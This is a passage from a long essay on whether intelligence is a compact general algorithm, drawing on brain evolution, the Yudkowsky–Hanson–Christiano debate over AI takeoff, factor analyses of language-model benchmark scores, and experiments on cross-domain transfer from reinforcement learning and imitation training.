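The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what we would expect in a primate with a brain that size. This suggests that evolution enlarged an existing design instead of producing a new one.

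Size alone can't explain human abilities, though. The cortex of a long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons as a human's. Yudkowsky also points out that organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If our ape-like ancestor *Australopithecus* had needed only a larger brain to become human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, even though the two species' brains look much the same.

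Both observations could be correct, because a neuron count might not reveal a small change in how neurons learn. The anatomy makes it less likely that humans gained many entirely new organs for thinking. It doesn't show whether evolution improved one general algorithm or adjusted many existing parts.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four chemicals, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each connection leads would take up about 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

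The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain rather than a full wiring diagram, and experience has to supply much of the detail. Supporters of the compact model see this as evidence that the recipe for intelligence is short.

But a short rule can also produce detailed wiring without any learning. "Connect each cell in this layer to the cell opposite" could specify a billion connections in a few words. Spiders inherit enough instructions to build webs without lessons. At 775 megabytes, the genome is also about 6,000 times the size of the million-bit predictor used earlier to illustrate Legg's theorem. Even if only 1% of the genome described the brain, there would be room for a general learning algorithm and thousands of specialised instructions.

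The time available sets a tighter limit, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Chemistry, driving and tax law are too recent for evolution to have selected for each separately. People must be able to do them because older abilities have very wide uses, because people learn from one another, or both.

### Many genes with small effects

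In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA and test scores of about 270,000 people. They linked 205 regions of the genome, containing or affecting about 1,000 genes, to differences in intelligence. Each common variant has a tiny effect. At first sight, this seems to suggest that intelligence consists of many separate parts.

However, a simple mechanism can vary for thousands of reasons. Petrol engines all work by the same short cycle, but two engines of the same model may differ in power because of small variations in their valves, pistons and fuel pumps. A learning algorithm made of living cells likewise depends on thousands of genes that help build and feed the cells.

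Natural selection also tends to leave few variants with large effects. If a mutation greatly improved thinking and had few drawbacks, it would eventually spread to everyone and no longer explain any differences between people. A mutation that did great harm would usually disappear. We should therefore expect the remaining variants to have small effects under either model. Anyone who tried to raise human intelligence by editing common variants would need to make a great many edits, but we can infer little from this about how much an engineer could gain by changing the algorithm itself.

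### General factors in other animals

If animals also have a general factor, it can't depend entirely on language or school. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found support for general intelligence in rodents and primates, though results varied between studies. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation.

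A similar pattern appears between species. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues compared reports on 62 primate species and found that those that often used tools also tended to invent new behaviour and learn from one another. These abilities would have less reason to go together if evolution usually added one isolated skill for each problem an animal faced.

The evidence has since become weaker. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185, less than half the average in people. If ten tests all correlated at 0.185, the first component would capture about 27% of the variation, about half as much as if they correlated at 0.5. Some of the correlation may come from temperament, since an animal that isn't afraid of the equipment has an advantage on every test. And in animals, as in people, a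 general factor could come from many overlapping parts.

### Did each gain take longer than the last?

Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue directly about returns. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, an early human with a larger brain, and about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If each step had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second would have taken 32 million years.

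This comparison assumes that the two steps were about equally large, but nobody can measure their sizes. Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem, but thinks evidence such as tools, campfires, throat shape and skull size shows that progress was steady or slightly accelerating.

He also argues that if improvements had become much harder, our ancestors' progress would have slowed and other species would have begun to catch up. Poison follows that pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none has a monopoly on good poison. But chimpanzees did not develop even a simple language while humans were developing grammar.

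Perhaps humans kept improving only because evolution worked harder on their brains. As people came to compete more by thinking, selection for intelligence probably did become stronger. Yudkowsky agrees, but he argues that this can't hide a steep fall in returns, because evolution has trouble using very small improvements. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, then:

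chance of spreading to the whole population = 2s

generations needed = 2 × ln(N) / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, it has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If the advantage of successive mutations had kept shrinking at this rate, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

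The formulas limit how far the *reproductive* value of each mutation can have fallen, not how much each one improved thinking. Yudkowsky mentions that if everyone wants to mate with the cleverest person available, being slightly cleverer can bring many more children. Culture could have the same effect, because a slightly better learner gains much more from a group that knows a thousand useful things than from one that knows ten. Improvements in learning could therefore have become smaller while their benefits stayed the same or grew.

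Our ancestors may also have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if apes on most planets never become intelligent, intelligent observers would find themselves on the planets where intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky answers with an argument based on Hanson's work. Suppose many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock normally takes much longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to spend about an hour on each lock, whether a lock normally takes ten hours or a hundred. In the same way, an extremely unlikely step in evolution should have taken up a sizeable part of the history of life. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short for such a step.

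Yudkowsky expects something similar for AI. He compares human intelligence to icing on a cake that evolution had mostly baked by the time of the chimpanzee. He would be astonished if engineers who had built the equivalent of *Homo erectus* then took longer to do the rest. He makes an exception for systems that match *Homo erectus* on most problems without working like it. Language models may be such systems, since they write fluently but never went through a stage resembling an ape's mind. If so, the order in which evolution produced abilities is a poor guide to which ones engineers will find difficult.

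### Why brains grew

Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the human brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of the current 20% or so. If more thinking had almost no value, evolution would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in the immune system. Similarly, a person whose rooms are already bright enough pays less for electricity after buying more efficient light bulbs.

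Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figures. He concludes that better algorithms made each extra bit of brain more valuable. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox. For example, if lighting becomes cheap enough, people may install so many lamps that they spend more on lighting than before.

His argument implies that the return on brain size rose as algorithms improved, but the returns could still have been diminishing at every stage. Suppose the benefit of a brain grows with the square root of its size, and each extra gram requires the same amount of food. Evolution enlarges the brain until the burden of feeding another gram outweighs its benefit. If a better algorithm then doubles the benefit at every size, the ideal brain becomes four times as large, even though each gram still adds less benefit than the one before.

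Brains could also have grown without better algorithms. In the same example, halving the effort needed to get food makes the ideal brain four times as large. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking gave early humans much more energy from their food. Living in larger groups could also have made existing forms of thinking more useful. Brain growth is therefore good evidence that thinking became more worthwhile for our ancestors, but weaker evidence that their algorithms improved.

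Yudkowsky accepts that the evolutionary record reveals little about the exact returns. But it rules out the claim that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since modern humans did not need brains a hundred times as large as their ancestors'. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and although difficult births may limit the size of a baby's head, some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth. The benefits of a larger brain may therefore no longer have outweighed the drawbacks.

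### What people learn from one another

In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently left out the steps that made it safe to live on. In a 2015 book, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses their story to argue that people depend less on individual intelligence than on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated.

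Henrich describes a feedback loop. When a group knows how to cook, hunt and make tools, good learners benefit more, so evolution favours larger brains and better imitation. Better learners then add to what the group knows. The loop is hard to start, because a large brain is a net disadvantage until there is a lot to learn, and knowledge doesn't build up until somebody can learn it. Henrich suggests that living on the ground helped. Our ancestors had free hands, could find tools that others had dropped, and gathered for protection in larger groups, where there were more people to copy. He calls this part of his account speculative.

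Hanson holds a similar view. He told AI Impacts that the ability to accumulate culture is the key difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that a human without culture wouldn't be much more capable than a chimpanzee. To learn a skill from a neighbour, someone has to watch closely, match the neighbour's movements to their own and control their hands well enough to copy them. Language requires finer control of the mouth. Hanson thinks modest improvements in such abilities carried humans past a threshold, without any new brain architecture. He says he would reconsider if researchers found a major architectural difference, such as a special mechanism for abstract thought.

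This fits Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools, but fits less well with his expectation of steady progress, because a few modest changes to the brain eventually led to cities and spacecraft.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All three groups did physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, and social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding a pointing finger.

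| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The children were far ahead only at the social tasks, which suggests that humans evolved special skills for learning from others. If evolution had simply improved general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds of task.

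The comparison wasn't entirely fair. Humans ran the tests, so only the children were learning from their own species. Toddlers also have years of development ahead of them, and human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. A better learning algorithm might show most of its benefits only after years of use.

Even if the result is right, a specialised skill can have very general effects. A child who is good at copying others can use that skill to learn cooking, toolmaking and eventually chemistry. In this respect, imitation is more like a better learning rule than one more skill.

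### Was the human advance a one-time gain?

As discussed earlier, if humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly by starting to accumulate knowledge, AI may not be able to repeat the gain.

Yudkowsky considers a second possible threshold. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't represent, such as the number 37. Perhaps any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything, so a more general mind would gain nothing. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a "General Intelligence Theorem" along these lines. On this argument, large populations, shared knowledge and a single threshold of abstraction explain nearly all human success, which leaves little evidence that better algorithms or larger brains would bring similar gains.

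Yudkowsky replies that culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees given a device that copied skills directly from one brain to another still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. It may therefore be impossible to separate the contributions of culture and intelligence. Suppose humans are ten times as able as chimpanzees and have a hundred times as much knowledge to work with, and the two multiply. Humans would then be a thousand times as productive, but there would be no correct answer to how much of that came from culture alone.

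He finds the idea of a threshold for abstraction even weaker. Some people will probably never understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, and the simulation would understand linear algebra even though the person wouldn't. A mind that can compute anything in principle may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

Yudkowsky also expects further thresholds because of what people cannot do. They cannot upgrade their own brains, follow a billion steps of reasoning without a mistake, or copy an expert a thousand times and put the copies to work. These limits are good reasons to think that more large gains are possible, but they don't show how large the gains would be. The most valuable gains may not require a better algorithm, since a company could copy a skilled AI a thousand times without making it any more intelligent.

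### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks human history is a poor guide to the pace of AI for a different reason: evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that the tasks chimpanzees face have little to do with science, toolmaking or culture. Simple changes may have existed that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection for them. Evolution favours traits that help an individual reproduce, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, even if the species eventually gains a great deal.

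Once these abilities began to matter for survival, evolution could improve them quickly, so humans would seem to an outside observer to have leapt ahead. But AI developers try to make useful systems from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements earlier and usefulness to increase more smoothly. If he is right, general intelligence could still be a compact algorithm, but that algorithm would not have to arrive as suddenly in AI as human abilities did in evolution.

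*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives some support to Christiano's explanation but describes it as far from proven. Other animals may lack culture because it isn't very useful until they can copy accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failed copy comes, on average, on the tenth attempt. At 95% it comes on the twentieth, and at 99% on the hundredth. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore greatly extend how long knowledge survives, even if evolution favours culture all along. One reader replied in the comments that some skills are easier to copy than others. A group that keeps forgetting how to build a house may still remember how to catch a fish, so a species could still accumulate skills gradually.

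The post also argues that developers are unlikely to avoid evolution's mistakes. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. If developers overlook a simple idea for years while computing power keeps growing, they may make a sudden leap when they start using it. The post gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement.

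A commenter who defended Christiano objected that evolution had been selecting for something other than culture, not that it was bad at producing culture. The commenter gave the example of a physicist who studies mathematics only when he needs it and, after years of physics, picks up abstract algebra very quickly. A graph of his skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because he hadn't been trying to learn it before.

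*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that before culture, each animal began learning almost from scratch, and what it had learned disappeared when it died. Each animal's brain went through billions of learning steps, but evolution could change the next generation's genes only slightly. Progress was bound to speed up when people began to keep what others had learned. AI developers, by contrast, don't throw away everything their systems have learned after each small change to the design, so they can't get as large a speed-up from this source.

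Christiano and his critics could in principle settle part of their disagreement by breeding monkeys over many generations for progress towards culture and technology. If the monkeys improved steadily, the sudden human advance probably came from what evolution had been selecting for. If they made little progress for a long time and then improved rapidly, the abilities themselves may have a threshold. The post leans slightly towards a sudden advance, while Christiano's defender expects a smoother one.

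## Whether AI abilities rise together

AI developers have built thousands of models and tested many of them on the same questions, so researchers can look for a general factor in AI models, as Spearman did in people. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at law and programming, one underlying ability might explain all three results. But developers can also pay to improve each subject separately, which would make the scores rise together too.

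### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. To look for a general factor, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on law questions, and 10%, 15% and 20% on reading clocks in photographs. If a researcher rescales each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the two sets become identical. They therefore correlate perfectly, and one number per model captures all the variation.

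With more benchmarks, a researcher can calculate the first principal component, as psychologists do with human test scores. The more of the variation in scores this component explains, the stronger the general factor. Factor analysis, a closely related method, is also designed to exclude variation peculiar to a single benchmark, such as the effect of confusing instructions.

Even random data has a first principal component. To see how much variation one can capture by chance, researchers shuffle each test's scores among the models thousands of times. A real general factor should capture more variation than the first components from nearly all the shuffled datasets.

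The rescaling removes any information about how good the models are, so abilities that rise together can produce a general factor even if they remain far apart. In the example, the analysis finds a perfect general factor although all three models know the law and can hardly read a clock.

### The first results

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these captured 82% of the variation in the models' scores. The factors were moderately correlated, so models that were good at one tended to be good at the others.

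The sample of 29 models was small for this method, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Many of the models were also versions of one another, including several sizes of GPT-3. A second statistical method gave similar factors, but it used the same models.

Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, partly by comparing names, which left 591. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

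AI models may have a stronger general factor than people partly because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck has less effect on their scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human test battery, with no spatial puzzles, for example. Three of them, which all tested general and professional knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or more and were almost the same test.

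### One factor in 156 models

More recent work has found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. A comparison with chance gave no reason to add a second factor.

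This is good evidence that a model's score on one popular benchmark helps predict its scores on the others. Haznitrama and colleagues treat it partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because developers learn little about where a model is weak from ten tests that measure much the same thing. They therefore built three tests of their own, and the results were less clear-cut.

### Did the general factor weaken?

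Analysing all 156 models together could hide changes over time. Krakauer looked for such changes in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Developers had published only 42% of the scores he needed on 14 benchmarks, so his main analyses use fewer models and benchmarks. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation.

He then divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks:

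| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. He thinks that AI companies at first all trained larger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Later they specialised. Some trained models to write programs or use tools, and from September 2024 some released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

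The last figure comes from only four models, too few for a statistical test. Even with seven models, shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four. The drop to 64% is therefore very weak evidence that reasoning models broke up the general factor.

The earlier decline has better support. On five benchmarks, including one on graduate-level science, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. Each figure comes from seven models, and both are well above what shuffling produces. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in how companies built their models.

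But the share can also fall because the models have become more alike. Suppose models vary in general ability with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each of five benchmarks adds unrelated variation of 1 point. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92% of the variation. If the next group of models varies only half as much in general ability, the correlation falls to 0.69 and the share to 75%, even though the abilities are organised in the same way. This may have happened between the two periods, because average scores rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ.

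Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the first component from the scores of the 19 models. Of the 10 correlations between what remained, 7 were negative. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, because what remains of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, the others tend to be low. With five equally related benchmarks, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

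The subtraction can't explain all the structure in his results. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Models may therefore have one ability for hard reasoning and a somewhat separate one for routine procedures. But this pattern was unstable. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science was 0.92 in one group of seven models and 0.13 in the other.

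### Larger and later models

Unlike human test-takers, AI models can differ in size by a factor of a thousand. Larger models are usually better at most things, so a sample that mixes small and large models will show a general factor for that reason alone. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size could account for about 29% of the variation in the general factor.

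Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size on scores. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to. The study used 4,395 models and 19 tasks, such as following a logical argument, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores for recognising a funny misspelling of a name, but only 12% for working out who was lying.

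Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which takes size into account, this became two large factors accounting for 41% and 36%. But that analysis also rescaled the scores to correct for how they level off near the top and bottom of a test. Rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so it was the rescaling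 that split the dominant factor.

The preferred analysis was also somewhat better than a rival method at predicting scores on tasks it had not been fitted to, with smaller errors on 12 of 19 tasks. But the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Release date causes a similar problem, because later models are usually better at everything. Krakauer found that a steady upward trend accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. When he removed the trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A general factor remained, so release date doesn't fully explain it either.

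Correcting for model size and age may remove too much. If a larger network learns every subject better, its size is one cause of its general ability, and correcting for size hides that effect. If most companies adopt a better training method in the same year, removing the trend over time also removes the method's benefit. The corrected figures show whether models of similar size or age still differ in general ability, but the compact model is mainly about what happens when developers improve the learner.

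### Shared data and shared targets

Nobody has controlled for two other influences that Krakauer mentions. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give the models the same strengths. Developers also work to raise their models' scores on the benchmarks that customers and rivals watch.

Both influences can produce a general factor without any transfer between skills. Suppose ten laboratories have budgets from $10 million to $100 million, and each divides its money equally among ten unrelated skills. As with the computers that differed only in processor speed, the same model will come first on every skill and the same one last, even though money spent on one skill, such as chemistry, improves only that skill.

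Even under the distributed model, we should expect AI scores to rise together as long as companies want broadly capable products and some have much more to spend than others.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), an analysis by Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how a company's priorities might appear in the data. Its first component was general capability, much like Epoch's own index. The second separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called this "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples. Claudiness could reflect two separate abilities inside AI models or just Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding and office work, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

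### Equal growth and equal levels

Benchmark percentages are hard to compare, because 60% on one test may be more impressive than 90% on another. METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, puts different subjects on one scale. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended this measure from software to subjects such as mathematics, science questions, video and operating a computer by looking at the screen.

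For software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight grew at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. Self-driving cars were improving much more slowly.

If two horizons both double every four months, the ratio between them stays the same. A 64-fold gap is six doublings, so the weaker ability stays two years behind the stronger one. When the AI can do an eight-hour programming job, it can handle only seven and a half minutes of on-screen work. Two years later it can do an eight-hour job on screen, but its programming horizon has grown to 512 hours.

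These abilities rise together when measured by growth rates alone, but the ability to use ordinary office software is two years behind, which matters to an employer who needs it. Equal growth also doesn't show that one improvement produced both gains, since developers were increasing computing power, data and staff for many kinds of work at once.

METR had to estimate how long people take on many of these tasks, so the gaps are approximate. The time horizon also works best for tasks that get harder as they get longer. A question about a two-hour video isn't necessarily harder than one about a ten-minute video if the answer is in one scene.

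### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to place AI on a single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they call human abilities "familiar intelligence" because we know roughly which skills go together. For example, someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the chairs in a room. AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others, even within one subject.

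They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argue that no single number can summarise it without arbitrary choices. Suppose one AI scores 90 on legal questions and 30 on interpreting images, while another scores 60 on both. Both average 60, but a law firm would reasonably prefer the first and a robot manufacturer the second. Legg and Hutter's measure produces a single number, but only because they chose to give simpler environments more weight.

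A single silly mistake therefore doesn't prove that an AI lacks great general ability, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that it can do anything else.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, and the results support this description, at least for the models available in 2025. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player has to find it without reopening boxes unnecessarily. The models received a full record of their previous moves, so they didn't have to remember anything.

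The best models did at least as well as people when the boxes appeared as text, but several models scored close to zero on the harder version when the boxes appeared only in an image. People working from the image without a record of their moves averaged 0.88 out of 1. Adding a text description to the image raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, but its scores varied widely across three identical attempts.

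GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people on which versions of the tests were harder, about as closely as people matched one another. The other eight models either showed no match or did relatively better on the versions where people did worse. Only 11 people took part, so the human pattern is uncertain.

These ten models nevertheless fit the idea of a general factor quite well. Across the models, average scores on the three new tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. A model can be better than other models at nearly everything and still have weaknesses that no human expert would have.

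That limits the argument about strange intelligence. If a new model beats an old one on every test, any sensible weighting puts it ahead, and a single scale does no harm. The weights matter when each model scores higher on some tests, as with competing products released in the same month. They matter even more when people compare AI with humans, because their strengths and weaknesses are so different.

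Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make the related proposal in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should measure how widely and reliably a model succeeds instead of how much intelligence it has. They point out that two models can have the same average score even though one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. They also found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, were not always the ones users preferred.

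Dhar and colleagues correctly conclude that broad ability doesn't require a single underlying trait, and the ten laboratories with different budgets are an example. But a mismatch between performance on puzzles and user preferences doesn't show that the trait is absent, because people may prefer a model for being polite or quick.

### From correlations to mechanisms

Strong correlations rule out one version of the distributed model, in which skills are independent and companies also invest in them independently. If that were true, an AI system's score in mathematics would not help predict its score in law. The correlations also mean that a buyer can often guess from a few benchmarks how a system will do on similar ones.

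Correlations between AI models' test scores can't show why the scores go together. One learning algorithm could produce the pattern, but so could shared training text, larger budgets or a set of overlapping parts, as in Thomson's sampling model. Weak correlations wouldn't refute the compact model of intelligence either, because an algorithm that every company shared would not make some AI models better than others. If two companies used the same algorithm, but one trained its model mostly on code and the other mostly on medical records, the first model would be better at programming and the second at medicine.

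Changes to a single feature of a model are more informative. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). This suggests that the same training can help one ability and harm another. But companies chose which models received this training, and those models may have differed in other ways. To measure transfer, researchers need to train one of two identical copies of a model in a single field, then test both copies in other fields.

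## Whether training an AI in one field improves it in others

Engineers can test whether training in one field improves an AI in others by making two identical copies of a neural network and training only one of them on mathematics. If that copy then does better at programming than the other, the mathematics training is the likely reason, because both copies have the same size, earlier training text and developer. Correlations between benchmark scores are much harder to interpret because the models being compared differ in these ways.

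The trained copy may have learned to reason better, or it may only have learned to give its answers in the form the test expects. The result may also not hold for other models.

### Two ways to teach mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learned to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The researchers then tested the copies on mathematics and on other subjects, with these percentages correct:

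| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The copy that learned from rewards and the copy that learned by imitation improved about equally at mathematics, but only the first improved everywhere else. Imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at simple tasks such as following instructions. A second imitation copy, which learned from shorter solutions, also got worse at both.

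The planning result may be the weakest evidence of transfer, despite the large gain. All the copies rose from about 11% to between 65% and 70%, whichever way they learned, so the original model may have been able to plan already but failed to present its answers properly. On the other three reasoning tests, rewards raised the average by 9.5 points, compared with 26 points in mathematics. Some of the investment carried over, but we can't calculate what share, as we could in the 100-task example, because points on different tests aren't equivalent.

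The steep losses from imitation may also be partly due to the form of the model's answers. On a test of spotting false statements, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone.

Huan and colleagues also compared each copy's word-by-word predictions with the original model's. Learning from rewards changed the predictions much less than imitation did. In mathematics, rewards mostly affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problem. This suggests that rewards strengthened a general habit of reasoning, while imitation made the whole model write more like another model.

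The same researchers tested more than 20 existing models and found a similar difference between the two methods. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence, although it covers only one base model. The experiment also complicates the compact model's prediction, because every copy was trained on the same subject matter, yet the gains spread to all the other subjects after training with rewards and to only some of them after training by imitation.

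### Which fields need their own practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compiled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting what a piece of code will do without running it. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one field and tested it on all six.

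Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on a different field, but they improved little at logic, simulation or working with tables unless they were trained on that field. This held for both model sizes. Training on other fields also helped more on easy tests than on hard ones, and it barely helped on the hardest tests, including the ARC-AGI visual puzzles.

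Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from the text the models were first trained on. It included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so later practice in any field could bring out abilities the models already had. Logic puzzles were much rarer in that text, so the models had to learn to solve them.

To check this, the researchers gave the models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 50%, its test score improves greatly, even though it could already find the answer. On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model matched the trained one when both had 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, which use clues to establish who lives in which house, the trained models solved puzzles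 that the originals seemed unable to solve. The larger trained model also kept its lead over its original on mathematics, so this explanation doesn't account for all of the improvement.

If practice in one field mostly brings out what a model already knows about another, it is easy to overlook what developers had already spent training the model on text about the second field. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards improved the reasoning scores of Qwen models but did much less for other model families. Both their study and that of Huan and colleagues used Qwen, so both may show more transfer than researchers would find in other families.

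Training in one field can also harm performance in another. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The harder problems raised the score on one competition test from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the copy trained on them scored 73.1% on an easy programming test, compared with 82.3% for the copy trained on mixed problems. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have chosen the model that was worse at programming.

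By contrast, a copy that practised all six fields did about as well in each as a copy that had practised only that field, and sometimes better. The fields interfered little with one another, although Goldfeder and colleagues worry that a system with several tasks will do worse at each than a specialist. The mixed copy practised six times as many problems in total. Its breadth came from practising every field, roughly as the simple-learner model predicts.

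### A skill that networks can't learn alone

An AI may sometimes need practice in other tasks to learn a given one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extended the odd-or-even tasks that Michaud had used to test the quantization model. Each of four simple tasks was to tell whether the number of 1s in four positions was odd or even, and a fifth was to do the same for all sixteen positions together.

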